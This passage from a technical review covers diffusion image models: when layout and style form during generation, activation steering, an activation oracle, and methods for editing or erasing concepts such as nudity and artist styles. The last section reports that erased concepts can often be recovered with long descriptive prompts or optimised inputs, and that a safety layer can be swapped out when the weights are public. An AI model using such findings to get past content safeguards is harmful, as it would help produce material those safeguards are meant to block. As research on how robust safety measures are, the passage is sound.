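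*CAST* (2026) decodes newer models' estimates of the clean image at every step and uses CLIP to compare them with the prompt. The match rises steeply at first, then starts to level off after 11% of the run in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2 [dev]. The main layout is visible by then, but it may form earlier, since this method detects only what the decoded picture shows.

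### Layout, objects and style in sparse features

Tinaz and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to track layout and style in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained separate autoencoders, each with 5,120 features, on activations from the first, middle and last of 50 steps. To name the features, they generated images from 40,000 prompts and used other models to outline the objects. They labeled a feature "church" if its active area overlapped enough with the outline of a church.

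They then used the labelled features to predict where each noun in a new prompt would appear. In the first step, when the latent is still pure noise, features from the U-Net's bottleneck gave an overlap score of about 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match. The prediction is rough, and part of its accuracy may come from general habits such as placing subjects in the centre, but it agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that a seed tends to put objects in the same areas whatever the objects are. The predictions had nearly stopped improving by the middle step, though the features still became more specific. At the end, the area for "church" left out the doors and windows.

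Tinaz and colleagues also steered the bottleneck at different times during generation. In one test, they strengthened the features for one of ten objects in a chosen quarter of the picture and weakened them elsewhere. In another, they strengthened a feature for cartoons, paintings or beach scenes over the whole picture. The table shows how often the object ended up in the right quarter and how often the picture moved closer to the target look according to CLIP. The last column shows how much the restyled picture differed from the original.

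| Time of intervention | Object in the right quarter | Closer to the target look | Average gain in CLIP similarity | Change to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 40% of the run | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Next 40% | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Last 20% | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

Moving an object to a chosen quarter of the image worked well only early on, compared with the 25% success rate expected by chance. In the middle stage, strengthening "book" in the upper left of one picture turned a teacup there into a book instead of moving the large book already in the scene. The object in a given place could still change after the layout had become fixed.

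The success rates for style are harder to interpret because any increase in similarity counted as a success, and a random change would produce one about half the time. The average gain in similarity is more informative, and it was about three times as large in the middle stage as in the others. Early steering mostly rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style, while late steering changed only small textures.

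The layout test also used a strength setting ten times as high in the early stage as in the middle stage. Tinaz and colleagues needed the higher strength because the U-Net's skip connections let information bypass the bottleneck. The comparison between stages is therefore uneven, but the middle-stage changes already distorted the pictures, so a higher strength there would probably have damaged them further before moving anything.

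These results seem to conflict with those from prompt switching, where style had to be introduced early. Perhaps a new prompt has too little influence to restyle a half-finished picture, while a direct change to the activations can still do it. The two experiments used different models and definitions of success, so this is a guess.

### Asking questions about an unfinished picture

Probes and labelled features can find only what someone chose to look for. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a reader, the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle, that answers ordinary-language questions about activations from block 8, 14 or 20 of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A small network arranges a block's 1,024 image vectors as a 32 × 32 grid, shrinks the grid to 8 × 8 and passes it to Llama 3.1, an open language model. Training adjusts the small network and a LoRA adapter in the language model, but not the image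 model.

Some questions are about details stated in the prompt, such as what a person is repairing, and others are about details the prompt left open, such as the colour of the person's jacket. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote the questions and answers, and Yamamoto and colleagues discarded questions whose answers it could guess with sufficient confidence from the wording alone.

The test used 1,000 new images and 3,000 questions of each kind. GPT-5.6 Luna was also the main judge, so it might have favoured answers that resembled its own writing. Yamamoto and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation for step 6 of 28 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which gave these percentages of correct answers:

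| Source of the answer | Details in the prompt | Details left open |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle without activations | 12.2 | 35.9 |
| Oracle with another image's activations | 22.2 | 37.5 |
| Vision-language model with the decoded partial image | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Oracle with the right activations | 55.3 | 66.6 |

The two judges agreed on more than 90% of the oracle's answers. The 35.9% in the first row shows that many open details were still guessable despite the filter. The right activations added about 31 percentage points, a large effect for a step at which the picture is only a blur.

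The prompt can't explain the oracle's lead on open details. The oracle also outperformed a vision-language model that received both the prompt and the partial image, at all three steps tested. But part of this lead may come from training, since the oracle was trained on similar questions and the vision-language model was an off-the-shelf one. The oracle was still ahead at step 21, when the decoded picture should be fairly clear, leaving less hidden information to find. A vision-language model trained on partial images would be a fairer comparison.

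The column for prompt details illustrates the difference between information that is present and information that can be read. A language model that saw the prompt answered about 80–90% of the questions about these details correctly. The image network had received the same prompt, but the oracle recovered only about half of the details from the image vectors. Some of the rest may have been stored in the text vectors, which the oracle doesn't read. Yamamoto and colleagues describe an October 2026 study in which Omer Dahary and colleagues trained a reader on the text side of similar models. The study found that in early steps the text vectors also contain a lot of information about the finished picture, although its questions covered only images of a single person.

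### Which details become readable first

The oracle's accuracy on prompt details hardly changed across steps 6, 13 and 21, while its accuracy on open details tended to rise. Yamamoto and colleagues sorted the 3,000 questions about open details into 12 categories to see where the improvement came from. Accuracy improved little on questions about lighting, viewpoint, the arrangement of objects and whether an object was present, so most of what the oracle could learn about them was readable by step 6. It improved much more on questions about texture, clothing, hair, colour and the exact identity of objects.

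The oracle's answers about colour and material improved mainly between steps 6 and 13, and its answers about the number of objects between steps 13 and 21. This fits the prompt-switching results reasonably well. Steps 6 and 13 are 21% and 46% of the way through the run, so a colour could still be changeable at step 6, become fixed soon after, and be readable by step 13. The late improvement for counts is harder to interpret, because the layout may have determined the number of objects long before the oracle could count them.

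A finer timeline would require much more training, because an oracle trained at one step worked well at neighbouring steps but much worse at distant ones, and each took about nine days to train on one data-centre graphics card. The study also covers only one image model, with one training run per step, and relies on AI judges whose judgements nobody checked against people's. Agreement between two judges reduces the risk of an error peculiar to one, but both could make the same mistake.

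### Steering through the oracle

If the oracle has learned how the image model represents a pencil sketch, its answers should also provide a way to produce one. Yamamoto and colleagues tested this by training a LoRA adapter in the image model until the oracle, reading block 20 at step 6, preferred the desired answer to a question. The main part of the loss is

L = log(1 + exp(−[ℓ(desired) − ℓ(undesired)]))

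where ℓ is the average log-likelihood per token that the oracle gives an answer. Suppose the question is what medium the image is made in, and the scores are −1.5 for "Pencil" and −0.5 for "Photography". The difference is −1 and the loss is 1.31. If training changes the scores to −0.4 and −2.4, the difference becomes 2 and the loss falls to 0.13. A second term keeps the oracle's answers to general questions, such as what the main subject is, close to the original ones. Once trained, the adapter works without the oracle.

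The comparison covered eight attributes, including watercolour, anime, sepia, rain and golden-hour light, with 32 new prompts for each. One competing method was Concept Sliders, which train an adapter from opposing prompts. The other used the same training procedure as the oracle but took its answers from a vision-language model given the picture decoded at step 6. Each method could use any tested strength that kept the average change to the picture below a limit, as measured by DreamSim, a network that estimates how different two images look to people.

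| Limit on image change | Vision-language model | Concept Sliders | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16.4% | 16.8% | 40.6% |
| 0.4 | 27.3% | 56.6% | 67.6% |
| 0.5 | 31.2% | 75.8% | 81.2% |

At the tightest limit on change, the oracle's adapters did best for seven attributes. The exception was a minimal composition with a plain background, which appeared in 31% of the oracle's images and 44% of those from Concept Sliders. The gap narrowed quickly as more change was allowed. For example, Concept Sliders produced watercolours in 19% of images at the tightest limit and 100% at the next, while the oracle produced them in 84% and 91%.

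The 0.3 limit may exaggerate the oracle's advantage. Yamamoto and colleagues tried six strengths for the oracle's adapters but only four for Concept Sliders, each double the one before. A slider could have too little effect at one strength and exceed the limit at the next, and they tried no values in between. They also chose the best strength using the same prompts they used to report the results. Even so, the weak results of the vision-language version show that training against the blurred picture cannot replace reading the activations.

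### Finding the components behind an attribute

The oracle can also help to find which parts of the network produce an attribute. Swapping each of 1,375 components separately would require a huge number of runs, so Yamamoto and colleagues estimated their effects from gradients. For two prompts that differ only in the colour of a door, they scored each component c as

score(c) = ⟨w(red) − w(blue), g⟩

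where w is the component's output in each run. The vector g is the average gradient of the oracle's preference for "red" over "blue", calculated at 32 points between the two runs. If the outputs differ by (2, 0) and the gradient is (0.3, 0.5), the score is 0.6. A component scores highly if its output differs between the runs in a way that affects the oracle's answer.

They checked these estimates with activation patching on 16 new pairs of prompts for each of five attributes. Swapping 32 components succeeded in 86.3% of cases when the components were chosen with the oracle, 60.0% when they were chosen with the vision-language model, and 12.5% when they were chosen at random. For door colour, the oracle and the vision-language model both led to 87.5% success. For rendering style, such as oil painting or watercolour, success was 87.5% with the oracle but only 12.5% with the vision-language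 model, perhaps because the blurred picture at step 6 already shows a door's colour but not the brushwork.

Yamamoto and colleagues calculated the scores at step 6 but swapped the components at all 28 steps, so the swaps show which components can change an attribute but not when it is decided. They also selected prompt pairs whose images clearly differed in the attribute, so these were favourable cases.

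A component could score highly because it matters for images in general, not for the attribute in particular, and some early parts of the network did score highly for every attribute. To test this, Yamamoto and colleagues trained adapters on only eight components at a time, using four changes such as turning a red door blue or a photograph into an oil painting. The change appeared in 34.4% of images with the components identified for the attribute, 16.9% with those identified for an unrelated attribute, and 8.1% with random ones. The identified components therefore had a specific effect, but they didn't control every attribute well. Using them to make a dry subject wet succeeded in only 12% of images.

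## Editing concepts in the weights

Steering needs extra code that changes the activations every time the model runs, and anyone who has the model can leave that code out. Concept editing instead changes the weights once, and the model draws the chosen concept differently from then on. The aim may be to update a concept, such as a celebrity's hairstyle, or to stop the model from drawing it at all, which is called concept erasure.

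### Making one word produce another's output

In a U-Net's cross-attention layers, a token's key and value don't depend on the noise level or the unfinished picture, so a change to the matrices that produce them affects the token in the same way at every denoising step. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) used this property in TIME (text-to-image model editing).

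TIME takes a vague prompt, such as "a pack of roses", and a more specific one, such as "a pack of blue roses", and pairs up the words that occur in both. The vector at "roses" in the second prompt already contains some blueness, so TIME can ignore the vector at "blue" itself. For each pair, let cᵢ be the vector from the vague prompt and cᵢ\* the vector from the specific one. The old matrix W turns cᵢ\* into the output vᵢ\* = W cᵢ\*. TIME looks for a new matrix W′ that turns cᵢ into that same output while staying close to W:

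minimise Σᵢ ‖W′cᵢ − vᵢ\*‖² + λ ‖W′ − W‖²

The regularisation strength λ sets how strongly the second term holds the matrix in place. Setting the derivative to zero gives an exact solution, so the method needs no training:

W′ = (Σᵢ vᵢ\* cᵢᵀ + λW) (Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix. Orgad and colleagues applied this edit to the key and value matrices of all 16 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4. These matrices contain 2.2% of the image network's weights, and editing them took about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

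The evaluation covered 104 edits, each with five related prompts that should change and five neighbouring ones that shouldn't. After the edit from "a dog" to "a green dog", for example, a puppy should be green but a cat should not. CLIP classified 24 images per prompt. The desired attribute appeared in 88.1% of images from the edited prompts, up from 10.5% before editing, and in 69.0% of images from related prompts, up from 12.3%. But only 68.3% of images from the neighbouring prompts had their usual look, down from 90.1%.

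The formula explains this side effect. If the edit involves a single vector c, the output for any other vector p becomes

W′p = Wp + (v\* − Wc) (c · p) / (λ + ‖c‖²)

Every vector moves in the same direction, by an amount that depends on its dot product with c. The vectors for "puppy" and "cat" both change because they resemble the vector for "dog". Adjusting λ scales all of these changes together, so it can't change "puppy" without also changing "cat".

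### Listing what should stay the same

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the general restraint with a list of concepts to preserve. Their method, UCE, minimises

Σᵢ ‖W′cᵢ − vᵢ\*‖² + Σⱼ ‖W′pⱼ − Wpⱼ‖²

where the cᵢ are the concepts to edit and the pⱼ are the concepts to preserve. The solution is

W′ = (Σᵢ vᵢ\* cᵢᵀ + Σⱼ W pⱼpⱼᵀ) (Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ)⁻¹

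The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span the whole text space, which has 768 dimensions in Stable Diffusion 1.5. To guarantee this, Gandikota and colleagues add each coordinate direction to the list of vectors to preserve. If the preservation list contains only these directions, each with weight λ, UCE is equivalent to TIME.

A two-dimensional example shows how the methods differ. Let the old matrix be the identity, so every vector starts out unchanged. The edited concept is (1, 0), its target output is (0, 1), and the concept to preserve is (0.6, 0.8). Two independent vectors already span a plane, so UCE needs no additions here. Its two sums are

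Σ v\*cᵀ + Σ W ppᵀ = [0.36, 0.48; 1.48, 0.64]

Σ ccᵀ + Σ ppᵀ = [1.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64]

where a semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying the first by the inverse of the second gives a matrix with rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). TIME with λ = 1 gives rows (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1). The table shows what each matrix does to three vectors. In the last column, UCE also has (0, 1) on its list of concepts to preserve.

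| Vector | TIME | UCE | UCE with a longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited: (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| Preserved: (0.6, 0.8) | (0.3, 1.1) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.3, 1.1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.24, 0.76) |

TIME moves the edited concept only halfway to its target and still changes the concept that should stay the same. With λ = 0.1, the value Orgad and colleagues used, it would move the edited concept 91% of the way but shift the preserved concept to about (0.05, 1.35). UCE meets both requirements exactly but changes the output for the unlisted vector (0, 1). That vector is also the replacement concept, because the identity matrix maps it to the target output. In an edit meant to turn dogs into cats, "dog" would produce a cat, but "cat" would produce something else. Adding (0, 1) to the list helps, but three requirements are too many for a 2 × 2 matrix, so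 UCE meets each only approximately.

### Erasure, moderation and debiasing

The same formula serves several purposes, depending on the target v\*. To erase an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues set v\* to the output for a more general word. The name "Kelly McKernan", for example, gets the output for "art". To moderate a concept such as nudity, they use the output for an empty prompt:

v\* = W c(∅)

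For debiasing, they keep the concept and add a small amount of one or more attributes:

v\* = W (c + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …)

If c is the vector for "doctor", a₁ and a₂ could be the vectors for "male" and "female". The right α values differ between professions, so the method generates test images after each edit, measures the proportions and adjusts the values. Once a profession is within 5% of the desired proportions, the method adds it to the list of concepts to preserve, so that later edits don't undo the change.

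Gandikota and colleagues also erased individual objects from Stable Diffusion. They used ten classes, such as "church" and "French horn", and listed no other objects to preserve. An image classifier recognised the requested object in 78.2% of pictures before erasure and 2.6% afterwards. Its accuracy on the other nine classes rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%. Erasing all ten classes at once reduced recognition of them to 4.0% and barely affected images from ordinary prompts.

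Erasing hundreds of artists with this method made the model much worse at matching pictures to ordinary captions. In a 2023 test, Gandikota and colleagues erased up to 1,000 artists and measured this match with CLIP. The score was 31.32 for the original model, 31.22 after 50 erasures, 30.08 after 100, 21.06 after 500 and 16.79 after 1,000. With the same prompt and seed, pictures already looked noticeably different after 50 erasures, though they matched their captions almost as well as before.

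This test drew the erased and preserved artists from one list of 1,000, so each additional erasure also removed an artist from the preserved group. The collapse at 500 could be partly due to preserving fewer artists. In a separate test that erased only ten artists, UCE had to preserve at least 500 others to leave unlisted artists nearly unaffected. The size of the text space probably matters too, because redirecting 500 names that each point in a somewhat different direction takes up a large part of its 768 dimensions and leaves little room for anything else.

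### Fine-tuning methods

Other methods train the model to stop drawing a concept. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which Gandikota and another group of colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the model so that its noise prediction for the concept c moves towards

target = ε̂(∅) − η [ε̂(c) − ε̂(∅)]

Both predictions on the right come from a frozen copy of the original model. If the prediction for one number is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, the target at η = 1 is −0.1. The target follows the guidance formula with a negative strength, so training builds the effect of a negative prompt into the weights. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes two versions of ESD. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers and suits concepts tied to particular words, such as an artist's style. ESD-u trains the other layers and suits concepts that can appear without being named, such as nudity.

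Concept ablation, introduced by Nupur Kumari and colleagues in the same year, has a milder target. It trains the model to make the same prediction for "a Van Gogh painting" as for "a painting", instead of pushing the prediction away from Van Gogh.

MACE (mass concept erasure), which Shilin Lu and colleagues published in 2024, combines training with closed-form solutions. It first uses a closed-form edit to remove the traces of a concept that the text encoder leaves in the surrounding words. It then trains a separate LoRA adapter to suppress each concept, and a second closed-form calculation merges the adapters into one set of weights.

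Training can change parts of the network that UCE doesn't, which is sometimes an advantage. On the 4,703 prompts also used to test CASteer, Gandikota and colleagues found that ESD-u reduced nudity in Stable Diffusion's pictures by 64% and UCE by 49%. But ESD-u also changed unrelated pictures about twice as much as UCE did.

In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with ten objects on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They counted near-synonyms such as "tape player" as the erased object, which makes erasure harder. The table also includes AGE, which uses adversarial training, ConceptPrune, which removes individual neurons, and their own method, Double Projections. Before erasure, the model drew a recognisable object 85.9% of the time.

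| Method | Erased object still recognised | Drop in accuracy on other objects |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 7.2% | 19.5 points |
| ConceptPrune | 5.7% | 32.5 points |
| AGE | 9.6% | 5.6 points |
| UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 points |
| Double Projections | 0.8% | 2.4 points |

AGE's result shows that fine-tuning doesn't have to harm other concepts much. UCE was less reliable than its average suggests. It left golf balls recognisable in 56% of pictures, and erasing cassette players lowered accuracy on the other objects by 20.8 points. The closed-form methods took a few seconds, while the others took minutes or hours.

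### Protecting other concepts more strictly

UCE treats preservation as one goal among several, as the last column of the two-dimensional example shows. Zhang and colleagues derived how much a preserved concept p moves when UCE edits a single concept c:

‖ΔW p‖ / ‖ΔW c‖ = |cᵀN⁻¹p| / (cᵀN⁻¹c)

ΔW is the change to the matrix, and N is the matrix that UCE inverts. In the last column of the example, this ratio is 0.30 / 0.82, so the preserved concept moves 37% as far as the edited one.

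Double Projections instead requires ΔW p = 0 for every preserved concept. It finds the best edit that changes the matrix only along directions perpendicular to all of them. In the two-dimensional example, preserving one concept gives the same matrix as UCE, and preserving two makes any edit impossible. A 768-dimensional space leaves many more directions available, but when the list of preserved concepts is very long, the method protects only their main directions.

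Other objects still lost 2.4 points of accuracy because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, the exact guarantee applies only to the listed vectors. The text encoder mixes information about a word's position and neighbours into the word's vector, so "church" has a slightly different vector in every prompt. The same problem affects UCE and any other edit calculated from a fixed list of vectors.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, question whether an edit should add anything to the matrix at all. In a small experiment with the prompt "cat", they halved all the numbers in the key and value matrices, which had almost no effect on the pictures. Rotating all the columns of a matrix together changed the cat into something else, while rotating each column separately ruined the image. They conclude that direction encodes meaning and that the angles between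 columns matter for image quality. Their method therefore multiplies the old matrix by an orthogonal matrix P, which preserves all lengths and angles:

minimise ‖PWC₁ − WC\*‖² + ‖PWC₀ − WC₀‖², with PᵀP = I

The columns of C₁, C\* and C₀ are the vectors for the erased, replacement and preserved concepts. This basic version also has an exact solution. A refined version, which handles many concepts together, erases 100 in 4.3 seconds.

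Because an orthogonal matrix preserves angles, it can't always map an edited concept exactly to its target while leaving a preserved concept unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, the edited and preserved concepts are 53° apart, but the target and preserved concepts are only 37° apart. The best orthogonal matrix sends the edited concept to about (−0.14, 0.99) and the preserved one to (0.71, 0.71). Sun and colleagues report better erasure and preservation than earlier methods, but they formulated their method for U-Nets with cross-attention.

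Closed-form edits are also weaker in larger U-Nets. The key and value matrices have 19 million weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million in SDXL (Novello and Tonello, 2026, *Empty SPACE*). When Novello and Tonello used UCE to erase Van Gogh from SDXL, CLIP still detected the style in 86% of images. They suspect that UCE spreads tiny changes over too many weights. Their method, SPACE, adds a penalty on the size of every weight, which sets 80–90% of them to zero and concentrates the edit in the rest.

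SPACE lowered recognition of Van Gogh to 72%, the best result in the comparison, but it did more damage to Picasso, which it was supposed to leave alone, lowering recognition from 100% to 58%. Concept ablation lowered recognition of Van Gogh to 76% and kept Picasso at 82%. When Novello and Tonello erased Van Gogh and Monet together, SPACE did better, lowering recognition to 68% for Van Gogh and 74% for Monet while keeping Picasso at 92%.

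### Why diffusion transformers are different

TIME and UCE depend on the text embedding staying the same throughout the network. It does in PixArt-α, but *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) explains that in the joint attention of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the text vectors take up information about the image being generated. These models therefore have no fixed text embedding c to put into the formula. In FLUX.1 Kontext, a reference image also influences the text vectors. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) counts nine routes for information within and between the text, the reference image and the output.

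In the single-stream blocks of FLUX, text and image also share their key and value matrices, so an edit aimed at a word also changes how the model processes image patches. FLUX.2 has the same two kinds of block, and *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) notes that it has no single layer where text and image meet.

The text encoder adds another difficulty. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the vector for "nude" in T5, FLUX.1's main text encoder, with the vectors for the rest of T5's vocabulary. The three closest words were "lean", "deer" and "girl". Vector similarity is therefore a poor way to choose which neighbouring concepts to protect. T5's output for a prompt is also about 18 times as large as CLIP's, so searching through many prompts takes a lot of computation.

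Fine-tuning adapts more easily, because it needs only the model's predictions. Zhang and colleagues considered ESD incompatible with flow matching, since it works on predicted noise, but the formula carries over if the predicted direction v̂ takes the place of the noise:

target = v̂(∅) − η [v̂(c) − v̂(∅)]

*SHIFT* (2026) ran the official ESD code on FLUX.1 [dev], and Fan and colleagues used the ESD target in their own method, EraseAnything++. This method trains a LoRA adapter on the matrices that produce queries and keys for the text tokens in the double-stream blocks. It also penalises the attention that other tokens give to the erased word, and it shuffles the words of the prompt during training so that the adapter doesn't just learn to ignore a particular position.

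To protect other concepts, EraseAnything++ also penalises changes to the predictions for unrelated prompts. A fixed balance between erasing and preserving could let one goal overwhelm the other, so the method adjusts it after every step:

loss = L(erase) + λ L(preserve)

λ increases if the preservation loss has risen by more than a set tolerance, and otherwise falls towards zero. Another part of the training uses unrelated concepts suggested by GPT-4o, because T5's similarities are unreliable.

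### Results on current open models

Fan and colleagues adapted the older methods to FLUX.1 [dev] and tested them on the same 4,703 prompts. The first column of numbers is the total count of detected body parts, including armpits, bellies and feet. The second is the count for buttocks, female breasts and genitals only. The last shows how well images generated from 10,000 ordinary captions matched those captions.

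| Method | All listed body parts | Explicit parts only | Match with ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered FLUX.1 [dev] | 605 | 200 | 30.87 |
| ESD-x | 506 | 175 | 28.44 |
| Concept ablation | 344 | 97 | 29.05 |
| ESD-u | 312 | 87 | 28.07 |
| MACE | 256 | 94 | 29.52 |
| UCE | 173 | 50 | 24.56 |
| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 40 | 30.35 |

UCE has the lowest total, but EraseAnything++ removed more of the explicit content and did much less damage to ordinary pictures. UCE lowered the match with captions by 6.3 points in FLUX.1, compared with only 0.06 for an edit against nudity in Stable Diffusion. ESD-x barely worked, perhaps because FLUX.1 has no separate cross-attention layers for it to train. Fan and colleagues designed EraseAnything++, so the older methods might do better if their own developers adapted them.

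The same researchers also erased the styles of 100 artists while trying to preserve those of 100 others. ESD-x suppressed styles almost indiscriminately, with CLIP style scores of 20.9 for the erased artists and 21.2 for the preserved ones. EraseAnything++ scored 20.7 and 27.3. MACE scored 22.6 and 28.6, so it preserved styles slightly better than EraseAnything++ but erased the targeted styles less.

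*FlowErase-RL* (2026) trains a model with concept erasure as a reward, and *FlowErase-OPD* uses distillation to erase several concepts together.

Another solution is to edit the text representation before it mixes with the image. Zhang and colleagues applied both UCE and Double Projections to the embedding layers of a FLUX model's text encoders instead of its attention blocks. Recognition of the ten objects fell from 90.6% to 23.9% with UCE and to 1.0% with Double Projections, while accuracy on the other objects dropped by only 2.2 and 0.6 points. These tests used objects, whereas Fan and colleagues tested nudity, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that UCE's poor performance on FLUX.1 [dev] depends partly on where the edit is made.

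An edit this early works much like replacing the word in the prompt. For example, Zhang and colleagues redirected "church" to "temple" without changing the image network. The network probably still contains everything needed to draw a church, but confirming this requires a separate test.

Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, intervened slightly later in the model. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1 [dev] and the autoregressive model Infinity, the text encoder's output passes through a small layer before it enters the image network. Their method, BLOCK, replaces this layer with a transcoder, which has the same structure as a TopK sparse autoencoder.

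A transcoder learns to reproduce the original layer's output from the same input, rather than reconstruct the input, so it can replace that layer. Training requires only prompts and the outputs of the text encoder and the original layer, and doesn't involve running the large image network. Kumar and colleagues then find the features that are active on the words for an unwanted concept and redirect those features.

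BLOCK beat the competing methods by up to 21 percentage points at removing styles from FLUX.1 [dev], and it preserved other styles and objects better. It still worked when Kumar and colleagues removed several concepts one after another, which causes damage to build up with ordinary closed-form edits.

Kumar and colleagues emphasise that users can't simply detach the transcoder, as they could an external filter, because the image network needs its output. This protection is strong only if the original weights are secret. Those of FLUX.1 [dev] are already public, so anyone with a copy can put the old layer back.

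## Testing whether an erased concept is gone

A developer who says they have erased "church" from a model might mean that the model no longer draws churches when a prompt contains the word, that it no longer draws them from descriptions that avoid the word, or that it no longer represents churches at all. Each claim is stronger than the one before it and needs its own evidence.

Publications on erasure often shift from one claim to a much stronger one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) defines erasure as successful when prompts that include the concept do not produce images typical of it. The survey also describes erasure as removing concepts from a model's "generative capability", which is a much broader claim than its definition of success supports.

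### What a test by name can show

Many evaluations use only prompts that name the erased concept, so they can miss other prompts that still produce it. A closed-form edit of "church" hardly affects words with very different vectors, and UCE is designed to preserve certain other words. A description made of such words could still produce a church.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, that an edited model that draws a landscape for the prompt "church" may have lost the ability to draw churches, or may only have stopped connecting the word to them. A diffusion model draws a coherent picture even when the prompt is a string of random letters, so the edited model could be treating "church" as a meaningless word.

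### Names and descriptions

In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested both kinds of prompt on 206 concepts: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 brand logos and 7 kinds of inappropriate content. ChatGPT wrote the descriptions that avoid the names, and automatic detectors checked 30 images per prompt. The table shows the results for objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first two columns give the share of images that contain the erased object. The last two give the share that contain a different object when the prompt is for that object.

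| Model | Erased object, named | Erased object, described at length | Unrelated object | Similar object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% | 76.8% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| Concept ablation | 83.5% | 78.8% | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 38.3% | 87.8% | 74.6% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 26.2% | 93.4% | 86.0% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 29.5% | 91.6% | 79.4% |

MACE almost always suppresses an erased object when the prompt names it, but the object appears in 29.5% of images when the prompt describes it at length. The original model drew the object from these descriptions in 76.8% of images, so MACE still suppressed it in more than half of those cases. Wei and colleagues' conclusion that current methods remove concepts only superficially is therefore a little too harsh for objects. UCE was clearly worse than MACE when prompts named the object but slightly better with long descriptions, so testing by name is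 a poor guide to which method works best overall.

Results for erased celebrities need to be compared with the original model's. Given a long description, Stable Diffusion failed to produce the right person 92.5% of the time before any erasure, so a high failure rate afterwards isn't evidence that the erasure worked. The test is more informative for inappropriate content, and the result is worse. MACE lowered the rate of such content from 52.9% to 18.6% when prompts named it, but only from 39.4% to 34.5% when they described it at length.

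Studies report different detection rates even when the prompt names the erased concept. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested ten simple classes, such as airplanes and dogs, and still detected the named object in 26.5% of images after ESD and 18.5% after UCE. Lu and colleagues found at most 4.4% for either method on the same version of Stable Diffusion, but the two groups used different concepts, detectors and training settings.

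Weng and colleagues also tried inputs other than ordinary prompts. With one kind of input and full access to the erased model's weights, the concept appeared in 91.1% of images for ESD, 90.4% for UCE, and 56.0% for Receler, a method trained to resist hostile inputs. When the testers had only the original model's weights, the rates fell to 41.2%, 35.7% and 12.4%, respectively. All of these inputs came from pictures of the concept, so they supplied some of the information in the output.

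Outside researchers have often recovered concepts that developers reported as erased. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, 2025) found that models retained information about erased concepts across nine erasure methods and six concepts.

### Steering away or destroying

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways erasure could work. In "guidance-based avoidance", the edit interferes with how the prompt guides the model to a picture. In "destruction-based removal", the edit leaves that guidance intact but makes pictures of the concept unlikely whatever the prompt.

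The approximate formula for guidance, p(z) × p(c | z)ʷ, illustrates the difference. Suppose a model draws only churches, temples and beaches, with p(z) at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The caption "church" fits them with probabilities p(c | z) of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.01, and w is 3. About 96% of the pictures will then show churches. An edit that makes the caption fit everything equally well leaves only p(z), so 80% of the pictures show beaches, 10% temples and still 10% churches. An edit that instead sets p(z) to zero for churches doesn't change how well the caption fits the other pictures, so almost every picture shows a temple, the next best fit.

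Avoidance should therefore produce varied replacements, and destruction should produce consistent ones. To check this, Lu and colleagues generated 25 images per concept at increasing strengths of erasure. With gradient ascent, which trains the model to make pictures of the concept less likely, the images tended to converge on one alternative. Images from Task Vector, which trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often and then applies the opposite change to the weights, did too. The two versions of ESD gave more varied images. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this test can mislead. A UCE edit that redirects "church" to "temple" would consistently produce temples without destroying anything.

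Their other tests covered seven methods, ten objects and three art styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept. The second column gives results for the strongest test on the model's inputs. In the third, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited model ran the rest. The last column covers concepts that the edit should not have affected.

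| Method | Concept named | Strongest input test | Unfinished picture | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

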